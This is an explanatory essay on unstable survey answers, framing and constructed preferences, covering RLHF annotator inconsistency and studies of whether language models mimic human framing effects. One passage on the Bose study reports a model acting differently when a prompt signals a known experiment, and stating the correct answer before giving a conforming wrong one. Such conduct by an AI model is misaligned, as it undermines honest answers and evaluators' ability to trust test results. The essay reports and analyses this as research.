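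Freeder and colleagues looked for a way to tell whether survey answers are unstable because the questions are bad or because people's opinions are unsettled. Everyone in a survey answers the same questions, so if the questions are at fault, everyone's answers should be about equally unstable. Earlier researchers had compared people with more and less general political knowledge, with mixed results. Freeder and colleagues instead compared people who knew which party or candidate stood on which side of an issue with people who didn't. Among Americans interviewed in 1972 and 1976, average answers to four economic questions correlated at 0.88 between interviews for those who placed the presidential candidates correctly on all four issues, and at 0.36 for those who placed them correctly on none.

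Across six four-question scales from the United States and Britain, the two correlations averaged 0.82 and 0.34. Using four questions instead of one had raised stability by only about 0.18. The same person was also more likely to stay on one side of an issue when they knew the parties' positions on it. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

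People who know the parties' positions also hold more extreme views, which by itself raises the correlation used to measure stability. Freeder and colleagues got similar results with other measures, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. But Converse was asking whether people have real opinions, which stability doesn't quite measure. Knowledge went with stable views mainly among people who agreed with their party, and some of them may just repeat the party's position each time without having an opinion of their own. People without this knowledge had moderately stable views on abortion, so someone can fail Freeder and colleagues' test and still have a real opinion.

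Jenke and King think both sides are mostly wrong. In four experiments, they compared older election survey questions with versions rewritten to reduce measurement error, and none of the rewrites significantly changed how often people contradicted themselves. They also told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and asked them to vote for four offices on that basis. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45% of people did something else, as did about half of people across eight versions of the experiment.

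Jenke and King attribute this to randomness intrinsic to human beings. One model they discuss is probability matching, in which people choose each option with a probability equal to their confidence that it is right. Someone who is 75% sure of one of two options would give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time. Some people in the experiment may have spread their votes deliberately, since voters don't always want one side to win everything. But the model describes a possibility that Converse and Achen left out, that a person's answers can vary while the belief behind them stays fixed.

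None of these accounts easily explains the case of the woman and the speech. If she and everyone else had no opinion and tossed a coin, their chance of saying yes would be the same under both wordings. The extra word must have swayed some people in one direction. On Achen's view, she has an attitude that one of the wordings distorts, but a model of random error can't identify which one. Averaging the two versions doesn't help, because the average depends on how many questions mention freedom.

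### Preferences that the question creates

Some people contradict themselves in a predictable direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed this with 173 students and pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. The students chose one bet from each pair, and about an hour later named the lowest price they would sell each bet for if they owned it.

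The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of the 173 then put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Across all the pairs, 42.5% of the responses combined choosing the safe bet with pricing the long shot higher, and only 3.1% combined choosing the long shot with pricing the safe bet higher. The students weren't indifferent between the bets, since they had felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the ones they didn't. When 14 other students played for real money after long and careful instructions, the figures were 32.1% and 4.8%.

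Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute this to the way people work out a price. People start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. A bet that wins $4 can't be priced much above $4, but one that wins $16 can be priced much higher. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the chances of winning and losing. On this view, the students had no ranking of the bets beforehand, and each task led them to construct a different one.

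Even though the reversals came largely from overpriced long shots, neither the choices nor the prices are an obvious standard for correcting the other, because neither method took everything into account. In another experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic, with 49 pairs of bets, differences in the possible losses affected people's choices but not their prices, while differences in the possible wins affected only their prices.

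Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview in which Lichtenstein confronted a student with his reversal. He had chosen the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but his final price for the long shot was 550. Lichtenstein explained that she could exploit this by selling him the long shot for 550 points, swapping it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and buying that back for 401. He would lose 149 points, and she could then repeat the trades. He accepted that his answers were inconsistent and thought he might change something, but he could not find a change he believed in, and said that pricing the long shot below 400 would only be "to make myself look rational".

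This student answered very consistently when the question stayed the same, and a retest would have found almost no change in his answers. He contradicted himself because the two questions differed, so neither random answering nor random error describes him well.

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) argues that the amount people will pay can depend on an arbitrary starting point, while their later answers stay consistent with it. Students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy various products at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Those with numbers in the top half offered 57% to 107% more than those in the bottom half, depending on the product. Yet almost all the students offered more for a cordless keyboard than for a trackball. Someone who saw only how they ranked the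 products could easily conclude that they knew what each was worth to them.

Later researchers found smaller effects. *Replicating anchoring effects*, a post by Collins, quotes a study in which Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *A Misdiagnosed Failure-to-Replicate*, dispute another reported failure, arguing that its results were entirely consistent with the original. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early reports. Irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people will pay, but people whose price moves a little probably already had a rough idea of the product's value. The evidence that values are arbitrary from the start is much weaker than it was in 2003.

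If the woman forms her opinion about the speech only when someone asks, her yes and her no are both genuine, because she had no earlier opinion to misreport. But this account is a poor fit for people who would allow the speech however the question was worded.

### Finding a preference through practice

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, that people have preferences but must discover them. He argued that people respond impulsively and somewhat randomly to an unfamiliar choice. With repetition, feedback and something at stake, their choices become stable and reflect what they really want. Later still, they learn to take into account that other people are choosing sensibly too. The reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found would then be mistakes caused by inexperience. In support of this, Chu and Chu (1990) found that most people stopped reversing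 once experimenters had taken their money a few times in the way Lichtenstein described.

A person who stops losing money has learned that their choice and their price must agree. They may not have learned what they wanted all along, because they could make the two agree by changing either one. The student in the interview understood after one round that the two must agree, but still didn't know which to change. Practice may also create a preference, as when somebody gets used to whatever they happened to try first, and from the outside this would look the same as discovering one.

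Ariely and colleagues report that experience with a good did not weaken the influence of the arbitrary number. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, the same three researchers argue that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is pleasant or unpleasant even after sampling it. Students who had first considered paying to hear a poetry reading were keener to attend it for free than students who had first considered being paid to listen.

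Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe a middle position that they say most researchers hold. People construct their preferences when they are new to something, and the preferences become more stable with experience. That seems right for coffee, because people can taste a bad choice. They get much less feedback on their political opinions. The woman may never attend a speech against religion, and she can't compare how her town would turn out if it allowed the speech with how it would turn out if it didn't. If she has an undiscovered preference about the speech, experience is unlikely to reveal it.

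### Choices that no frame reverses

Economists who advise governments want to know what makes people better off, and they usually infer it from what people choose. When the choice depends on the frame, they need a rule for deciding which choices to count, even while psychologists disagree about whether people have a real answer apart from context. Economists devised these rules for decisions like joining a pension scheme, but the same reasoning applies to opinions.

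Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious rule under which option *x* counts as better for a person than *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the frame. If someone gives the same answer under both wordings, whether to allow the speech or to stop it, the rule treats that answer as their preference. The woman's answer changes with the wording, so the rule gives no ranking for her and the council learns nothing from her answers.

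The rule's main attraction is that it doesn't require any theory of what goes on in people's heads. But each added frame can only remove rankings, so if an economist includes enough strange wordings, hardly anyone will have a preference about anything. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the analyst leave out choices that people made while misunderstanding the situation. They mention American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road and step in front of a car coming from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. By the same reasoning, an economist could ignore the income reports that depended on whether the questions started at $5,000 or $25,000. With the speech, though, it is hard to find any fact that the woman got wrong under either wording.

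Goldin and Reck try to infer what the whole public wants from the people whose answers are consistent. If the words "the freedom" turn nobody against the speech, then 65.8% of Americans would have allowed it under both wordings, 28.3% would have refused under both, and the remaining 5.9%, including the woman, would have changed their answer with the wording. Among the consistent people, support is 65.8 out of 94.1, or about 70%. If the others have the same preferences on average, about 70% of the whole public wants the speech allowed.

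That last assumption can fail, because people who go along with a frame may differ from people who don't. Goldin and Reck suggest comparing consistent and inconsistent people with similar characteristics, or studying how the results change when more people choose consistently. Here the assumption hardly matters, since support must be between 65.8% and 71.7% whatever the 5.9% want. In their privacy example, 25% of customers follow the default and the possible range is 40% to 65%, so the estimate depends much more on the assumption.

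The method gives only a probability for the woman herself. If 70% of consistent people like her would allow the speech, an economist may guess that she would too if the wording didn't affect her answer. This guess assumes that she has an underlying preference.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, object to this step. They argue that much of behavioural economics treats a person as a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a psychological shell that produces errors. On this view, removing the errors would reveal the chooser's preferences. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think such a chooser exists.

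Their argument uses a man in a cafeteria who takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when it isn't. Even with complete information, unlimited attention, flawless reasoning and perfect self-control, he might still choose differently depending on where the cake is. Seeing the cake up close may make him want it more, and he can reason perfectly from a desire that depends on its position. Similarly, the word "freedom" may make the woman feel more strongly about liberty. She could be attentive and well informed under both wordings, and correcting her mistakes would not change either answer.

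This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to know what the woman would choose without the influence of a frame. It is a smaller problem for Bernheim and Rangel, who can leave her preference undefined. The critics have only shown that a context-free preference need not exist, and some people surely have one. When a person calls one of their own answers a mistake and sticks to the other from then on, an economist hardly needs to assume an inner chooser to justify counting the one they kept.

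### Valuing one thing in two ways

Most of these writers treat the woman's two answers as a problem. But the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Frame It Again* (2020) that a person can rationally value one thing differently under different frames, even while knowing it is the same thing.

Bermúdez's main example is Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before the goddess Artemis will let his fleet sail to Troy. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and his people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Economists would call this a cycle, since he ranks the act both above and below the alternative. Bermúdez thinks it is a reasonable response to a terrible choice. Each frame brings out considerations that matter and the emotions that go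 with them, and a king who saw the sacrifice only as obedience, or only as murder, would understand his situation less well.

Agamemnon has to act, and the act will be both a murder and an act of obedience however he describes it, so one could argue that he should weigh all the considerations together and reach one verdict. Bermúdez replies that no neutral description exists from which to weigh them, because the weight of each depends partly on the frame. I find this reply more convincing for some examples than for others. Bermúdez may well be right about Agamemnon, whose reasons are hard to compare. But I don't think "200 people will be saved" and "exactly 400 of the 600 will die" reflect two deep values in conflict. The speech example is somewhere in between. The woman may care both about liberty and about believers who would be insulted, but a single word is a weak basis for a second point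 of view.

Bartels (2003), in *Is "Popular Rule" Possible?*, takes a similar view of whole electorates, arguing that citizens have "attitudes but not preferences". Their attitudes are real and reasonable, but don't form a definite ranking of policies before someone words the question. This can be true even of strong opinions on familiar issues. In 1996 about 40% of Americans said that the law should always let a woman obtain an abortion as a matter of personal choice, yet a year later 39% of the same people favoured banning certain late-term abortions.

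Real votes have the same problem. In 1997 the city of Houston held a referendum on ending its affirmative action programmes. The original measure would have banned discrimination and "preferential treatment", and polls suggested that it would pass. The city council reworded it to ask whether Houston should end affirmative action when it hired staff and awarded contracts. The new version would have had the same legal effect, but voters rejected it by 55% to 45%. Bartels sees no way to say which result would have been the public's true opinion. (Some of Bartels's other examples are less convincing. Bartels insists that "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" refer to the same programmes, but Huber and Paris found that Americans don't understand the two phrases that way.)

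### What her real answer could be

The woman says no when asked whether the speaker should be allowed to speak, and yes when the question mentions freedom. People on every side of the argument can accept this description. It is all a researcher needs to predict her answer to either question, and a good simulation of her would have to reproduce both answers. But it doesn't help the council, which has only one decision to make.

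A researcher could summarise her answers as a distribution over contexts. If half of all questionnaires used each wording, she would say yes 50% of the time, but that number would rise to 90% if nine questionnaires in ten mentioned freedom. Another woman who tossed a coin under both wordings would also say yes 50% of the time. Knowing the wording would let us predict the first woman's answer perfectly but wouldn't help us predict the second's. A distribution describes both women properly only if it gives a separate probability for each wording, and the researcher has to justify which wordings to include.

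Alternatively, the researcher could show her both wordings, point out that they concern the same decision, and ask again. Her new answer has a better claim to be her real one than either of the originals, because she can now consider whatever each wording brought to mind. Bartels thinks this is why most people would find the answers about Communist reporters more legitimate when respondents had first been asked about American reporters and so took fairness into account. But Bartels also asks why anyone should stop there. A third question could bring up national security, and a fourth the reporters' families. No questionnaire can mention everything relevant, so someone always has to choose what to include.

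People don't always reach a considered answer, either. The student with the bets couldn't, and neither could many of the people to whom Kahneman and Tversky showed both versions of the disease problem. If the woman does settle on an answer, the conversation may have created it. But if she can explain it and still gives it next month under either wording, I think the council has good grounds to treat it as her opinion.

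There may also be no fact about whether she wants the speech allowed. One pair of conflicting answers is poor evidence for this, because she could have misheard a question, held a firm view that one wording obscured, or had good reasons on both sides. The evidence is stronger if her answers also vary when the wording stays the same, she can offer no reasons for them, and she doesn't care which one the council follows. Even then, she may have firm views about religion and about liberty, and lack only a settled way to apply them to this speech.

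### Human ratings used to train AI

Companies that train chatbots face a version of the council's problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators rate or compare a chatbot's responses. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, and then adjust the chatbot so that its responses get high predicted ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the judgments often aren't preferences, and that developers should check whether they are before working out how to combine them.

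Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had rated very similar items at least 15 points apart. They used two sets of ratings, both on scales that run to 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' responses to their own messages. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. The ratings were at least 15 points apart in 136 of the 683 PRISM comparisons, or about 20%.

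In 44 of those cases, the message, response and chatbot were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four categories and proposed a different treatment for each.

| Category | What it means | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it | 25 (57%) | Exclude the rating or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 (32%) | Improve the question and interpret the rating cautiously |
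| Measurement artifact | The rating reflects a confused or careless response to the task | 4 (9%) | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully settled one | 1 (2%) | Use it for training and preserve disagreements between people |

One annotator rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues count this as a non-attitude. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral response about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They class this as a constructed preference, because a neutral response can seem balanced or evasive depending on how one views it.

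The percentages describe only inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The sorting is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish a non-attitude from a constructed preference by whether the content gives people anything to have a preference about. Their finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude therefore follows almost entirely from the definition. In PRISM, people also saw up to four responses to their opening message at once. The annotator may have given the greeting 100 beside worse responses and 10 beside better ones, which would be a contrast effect in someone whose tastes were quite definite.

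The harm ratings in PluriHarms test wording more directly, because three pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of 281 comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute that difference to the wording, although it could also be a slip. They argue that carelessness can't explain the overall pattern, since annotators who passed attention checks were inconsistent too.

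Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. They also say that it shifted the average rating by 13.2 points, but that figure is the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

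They take the gap as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments, but the scale itself could produce some of it. If a person rates everything above 90, no two of their ratings can be 15 points apart, so harsh annotators will look consistent whether or not they have thought about the requests. Removing annotators at random would also overturn some close majorities, because fewer people would be left. The 18.6% shows that the choice of whose ratings to keep affects which requests count as harmful, but not that the new verdicts are better, because there is no independent record of how harmful each request is.

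Consistency is also an imperfect guide to what ratings measure. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative and another may always take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will pass every test of consistency even though their ratings measure different things. The woman with two answers about the speech would fail such a test, yet a developer could learn from her ratings that she cares about liberty when something reminds her of it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that constructed preferences carry some information but leave open whether filtering or reweighting the ratings would produce a better reward model.

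## Whether models react to wording and framing as people do

To simulate the woman in the last section, a model has to reproduce both of her answers about the speech. When it simulates a whole population, its answers should shift in the same direction as people's and by about as much, on the same questions and for the same groups. For example, the words "the freedom" swayed people in Taiwan but had no clear effect in Denmark, so they shouldn't sway simulated Danes. The answers should also stay the same when a change makes no difference to people, such as a minor spelling mistake.

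Researchers can't distinguish a good simulator from an unstable one by testing only famous, large effects. A model whose answers moved by 30 points after any rewording would appear to match people very well on the disease problem, where people's answers shift by about as much, but it would be badly wrong almost everywhere else.

### A first test, in 2023

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models' answers shift in the same direction as people's and whether harmless changes also affect them. They altered questions from Pew's national panel in five ways that affect people's answers. They turned questions into requests for agreement, swapped wordings such as "forbid" and "allow", reversed the answer options, added "don't know" to scales with a middle option, or removed the middle option. They also made three changes that shouldn't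 matter: occasional typos, two swapped letters in each longer word, and words with every letter scrambled except the first and last. This gave 2,578 pairs of questions. Nine models answered each question 50 times. Seven were built on Meta's Llama 2, and two were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

No model's answers shifted in the human direction on all five changes, and every model's answers shifted significantly on some of the harmless changes. The largest Llama 2 base model was the most human-like, but misspellings still changed its answers in tests of three of the five effects.

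Training with human ratings (RLHF) seems to have made the models' reactions less like people's. Llama 2's chat versions reacted less than the base models to most of the changes that affect people, especially changes of wording, and more to the misspellings. Where a misspelling significantly affected both versions of a model, the effect was on average 81% larger in the chat version.

Tjuatja and colleagues also found that a model can match people's opinions without matching how their answers shift when a question is changed. The two versions of GPT-3.5 came almost equally close to the real distribution of answers on the original questions, but their answers shifted very differently when the questions changed. A pollster who checks a simulator against published results therefore learns little about how a new wording will affect its answers.

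They found that in seven of the nine models, uncertain answers were no easier to shift than confident ones, and they count this as another difference from people. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it looks, because strong attitudes don't reliably protect people from such shifts either.

The study has other limits. It compared only the direction of the shifts, and it took the human directions from earlier research on other questions instead of giving the altered questions to people. It is safe to assume that a single typo wouldn't change people's answers, but less safe when more than one word is misspelled, as in a question about whether "pvarite citziens" may fly drones. Some of the paired questions also didn't match closely. In the published example for "forbid" and "allow", which changes much more than Rugg's single word, one version asks whether voting is a privilege that can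 be limited, and the other asks whether it is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden in any way. The models also answered without a persona prompt, so the study measured their default behavior and not their ability to imitate anyone.

### Agreement bias in newer models

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) notes that later studies have found both similarities and substantial differences between the response biases of people and models. Agreement bias is one of the clearer differences.

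Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected that Tjuatja and colleagues had tested for acquiescence bias with phrases like "wouldn't you say", which make it unclear what a "yes" means. Braun gave five newer models 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts. One version offered two named answers, such as "valid" and "void". Others asked whether the model agreed, or disagreed, that a clause was valid.

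People lean towards agreeing, but these models mostly did the reverse. On the English questions, GPT-4o chose the first of the two named answers 63% of the time. It accepted that answer only 42% of the time when asked whether it agreed with it, and 43% of the time (by saying no) when asked whether it disagreed. For Llama-3.3-70B, the three figures were 52%, 38% and 8%.

Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", regardless of what it means. The counts fit better with a tendency to reject the statement. In the "disagree" version, a model rejects the statement by answering "yes", and all five models did so more often than expected from their choices between the named answers. Under either explanation, the models don't reproduce the human bias.

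These results may not carry over to opinion surveys, because questions about contract clauses have correct answers. Braun also found no clear pattern in German or Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards answering yes and others towards no, and that current models still have this bias. A researcher who switches to a newer model may therefore get the opposite bias.

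### Gains and losses

One of the largest shifts reported in 2026 comes from a voting game in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). The models were told that everyone must choose A or B. In one version, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half choose B. In the other, those who chose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. The rules are the same except in an exact tie.

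Across 82 models from 11 families, B's share of the answers rose from 4.3% in the first version to 68.8% in the second. It rose from 0% to 100% among the Mistral models, but only from 25% to 35% among the DeepSeek models.

This differs from the usual gain-loss test. The first version states outright that A is safe, while readers of the second have to work that out, and only the second mentions everyone surviving. A reader could reasonably take those choices of emphasis as hints, as Sher and McKenzie argue people do. Wang and Zhang also had no human players, so we can't tell from the 64.5 points whether the models reacted more than people would.

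Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) stayed closer to the disease problem in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. In each of their four scenarios, 600 people, hectares or other units are at risk. A safe option saves a third of them, and a risky one saves all or none. The researchers described every scenario both as gains and as losses. In some runs, the model could first read up to four of seven cards with information about the options, such as their cost, timing and worst case.

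| Respondents | Chose the safe option, gain wording | Chose the safe option, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |
| People in 42 countries (disease problem) | 66% | 37% | 30 | not tested |

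(The gaps come from unrounded figures.)

All six models shifted in the same direction as people, but most shifted much further. Gemini's shift was about the same size as people's, but it gambled less often than they do on both versions of the question. About a third of people gamble even when the outcomes are described as gains, while Gemini almost never did. A sample simulated with Gemini could reproduce the framing effect and still be wrong by about 30 percentage points on each version.

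The extra information reduced the gap in five of the six models, but the reason is unclear. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so a model that gambles under loss wording would move towards the safe option after reading them, even if the wording affected it as much as before. The prompt format also changed when cards were available.

It isn't known whether information has the same effect on people. Chandramouli and Gernand gave the scenarios to 198 students, who could open up to four cards. When students opened no more than one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. When they opened more, their choices did not clearly differ between gains and losses. But the students decided how many cards to open, and they saw two topics only as gains and then two others only as losses, so topic, fatigue or curiosity could explain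 the pattern as well as information could.

### Models that reason before they answer

Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models that answer directly. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because an earlier study had found them largely insensitive to gain-loss framing. In that study, *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices between gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose almost the same way whether the gambles involved gains or losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were highly sensitive to the difference, more so than the people.

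Even so, the reasoning models' choices looked little like people's, which counts against using them as simulators. Their choices correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an imaginary agent that always maximises its expected payoff, while people's choices correlated with that agent's at only 0.14. Among the leading models, the highest correlation with people's choices was 0.42, from Claude Haiku 4.5, a conversational model. Of the open Qwen models, only those trained for mathematical reasoning behaved like the reasoning group, which suggests that this training makes the difference.

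The study also seems to use "framing" in an unusual sense. It scores a model as consistent if the model reverses its choice when gains become losses. This makes sense if a chance of winning $100 becomes a chance of losing $100, because the better bet becomes the worse one, but then the facts have changed as well as the description. A cautious person who takes the safe option both times would score as inconsistent without having contradicted themselves. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about the disease problem, where only the description changes.

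Reasoning models do react to framing when they give advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions in areas such as health, money and law. They worded each decision in two ways, for example as a 60% chance of a good outcome or a 40% chance of not achieving it. The recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 33.4% for GPT-5 and 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues had placed among the insensitive models.

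Perhaps the results for gambles and advice differ because a model can calculate a gamble's expected payoff but can't calculate whether somebody should accept a treatment. The models also switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases. Most often they said "uncertain" under the gain wording and "no" under the loss wording. Ge and colleagues offered only two options, so their results couldn't show a shift between "uncertain" and "no".

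When Zhang and colleagues put the probabilities into a standard form before three of the models answered, the share of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. This helps someone who wants steady advice, but a researcher predicting how patients will react to a leaflet needs answers that respond to the wording, since patients will read the leaflet as written.

Some changes of answer in a framing test have little to do with the frame. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, retold dilemmas to three small open models with the same facts but a different emphasis, and the models' decisions changed in 28.6% of cases on average. Ordinary paraphrases that kept the emphasis changed about 18% of decisions. Without that baseline, most of the models' general instability would have looked like a framing effect. Retellings that only made the consequences more vivid changed no more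 decisions than paraphrases did. Stressing particular values had a clear effect, changing 36% to 47% of decisions, compared with 18% to 22% for paraphrases.

### Acting out a famous experiment

With the information cards available, nearly all of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one scenario, an outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". Without the outbreak topic, the gaps were no more than 3 points. The mention of deaths may explain this, but the models may also have been reacting to a text they knew, since the scenario is very close to the disease problem, which appears in many textbooks and papers.

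*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this possibility with gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Half the prompts named the psychological experiment, and the rest presented the same task as routine. Bose used both the textbook story about an outbreak and an invented story about logistics failures, which the model was unlikely to have seen.

| Story | Framing effect, experiment not named | Framing effect, experiment named |
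|---|---|---|
| Textbook outbreak | 2 points | 62 points |
| Invented story | 2 points | 79 points |

When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the model almost always took the safe option with both gain and loss wording. When the prompt named it, the model took the safe option in the outbreak story 99% of the time with gain wording and 38% of the time with loss wording.

If the model had remembered the published percentages, the effect should have been larger for the textbook story. It may instead have learned a more general pattern, that participants in framing experiments avoid risk with gains and gamble with losses, and reproduced it. Naming the experiment may also have signalled that this was a test and changed the model's behaviour in some other way. Bose suggests mislabelling the task to see whether the model follows the label or the task, but has not yet done so.

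Naming the experiment had a similar effect in a well-known test of conformity, in which the other participants all give an obviously wrong answer. The model never went along with them until the prompt named the experiment, and then it did so 83% of the time. In some of those answers, it stated the correct answer before giving the wrong one. However, the model showed virtually no tendency to keep investing in a failing project because of money already spent, even when the prompt named that effect.

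Reproducing an experiment's result is different from simulating the people in it. The participants in the disease problem didn't know what it was testing, and they gambled because of how the outcomes struck them. A model that repeats the known result can match the published totals without representing anything about those people. It has no basis for predicting which people the frame will sway, and it offers little help with a wording no one has studied, which is where a pollster would most want a simulator. The result it repeats may also be out of date, since later samples of people showed a smaller effect than the original experiment.

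Researchers who tell a simulated respondent that it is in a study of framing may cause the effect they report.

Persona prompts can distort such results further. When Bose added a sentence describing the model as skeptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others, the effect for the named outbreak reversed direction, reaching 32 points. The model seems to have treated the description as an instruction to go against expectations.

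The contamination test covers only one model and one story of each kind, and it can't explain every framing effect in models. Answers from the six models in the table of gains and losses shifted by 27 to 79 points, although no prompt named the experiment. gpt-oss-120B is a reasoning model, so the lack of a framing effect without the label fits what Ge and colleagues found. The conversational models may react to loss wording for reasons unrelated to contamination, or they may recognise the familiar structure even when the prompt doesn't name the experiment.

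### News stories and simulated voters

Almost all these tests asked models to answer without imitating anyone in particular. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) used persona prompts and compared the results with an experiment on real people by Hopkins and Mummolo (2017). In that experiment, Americans rated federal spending in five areas. Some first received a news frame about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus.

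Bang and colleagues simulated 400 respondents for each of the four news frames, using two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B. They expressed each shift in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Their demographic personas gave only age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.

| Respondents | Average shift on the topic of the news frame | Correlation with the human pattern |
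|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | |
| Qwen, demographic personas | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Qwen, latent-predisposition personas | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Gemma, demographic personas | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, latent-predisposition personas | 0.31 | 0.70 |

Suppose that half the public favours more spending on the police and that opinions follow a bell curve. A shift of 0.10 standard deviations would raise support from 50% to about 54%, and a shift of 0.64 would raise it to about 74%. A campaign that relied on the simulation would expect its message to raise support by about 24 percentage points, when the real gain would be about 4.

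The correlation of 0.85 across 20 combinations of news frame and spending area means that Qwen's larger shifts tended to occur where people's did. It is high because it ignores the overall size of the shifts. A simulator that multiplied every human effect by six would have a correlation of 1. Some of the agreement is easy to predict, since a story about crime should affect views on crime more than views on health care. Still, it could help a researcher choose which messages to test on people.

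Bang and colleagues developed the latent-predisposition personas to address a related problem. A model given only demographic facts relies too heavily on the person's party, so its simulated Democrats and Republicans follow the party line on nearly everything. Real people, especially those who pay little attention to politics, have more mixed opinions.

The method therefore supplements the demographic facts with traits drawn at random rather than from real respondents' answers. Of the personas, 25% follow politics closely, 35% somewhat and 40% rarely. Each persona rates six values, such as tradition or security, as very, somewhat or not very important. For each issue, the prompt also states whether the persona is more liberal or more conservative than most people who share its politics, or about the same. Personas that follow politics closely never depart from their party, while those that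 rarely follow it depart on about four issues in five. In one example, a strong Democrat in his thirties rarely follows politics, is somewhat more conservative than similar people on climate change, and is noticeably more liberal on regulating banks.

With these personas, the part of the shift that exceeded the human effect fell by 46% for Qwen and 40% for Gemma, but the shifts were still three to four times too large. One plausible reason for the improvement is that a persona with a stated view on health care leaves the model less to fill in from a news story about health care. Answers to related questions similarly reduced user drift. If this explanation is right, the personas should help only with the issues they mention. Consistent with this, Bang and colleagues found that stated views on some issues didn't make a persona's opinions on unmentioned issues more realistic, although they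 didn't test this with news frames.

The figures in the table come directly from the models' answer probabilities. The full method also sharpens those probabilities, so that a persona asked twice will usually give the same answer, and then adjusts the results to match known totals. The full method made the overreaction worse, with the latent-predisposition personas shifting by 0.48 on Qwen and 0.38 on Gemma. Sharpening can magnify a small change. If a news frame raises a persona's probability of saying yes from 48% to 52%, Bang and colleagues' sharpening turns this into a rise from 37% to 63%.

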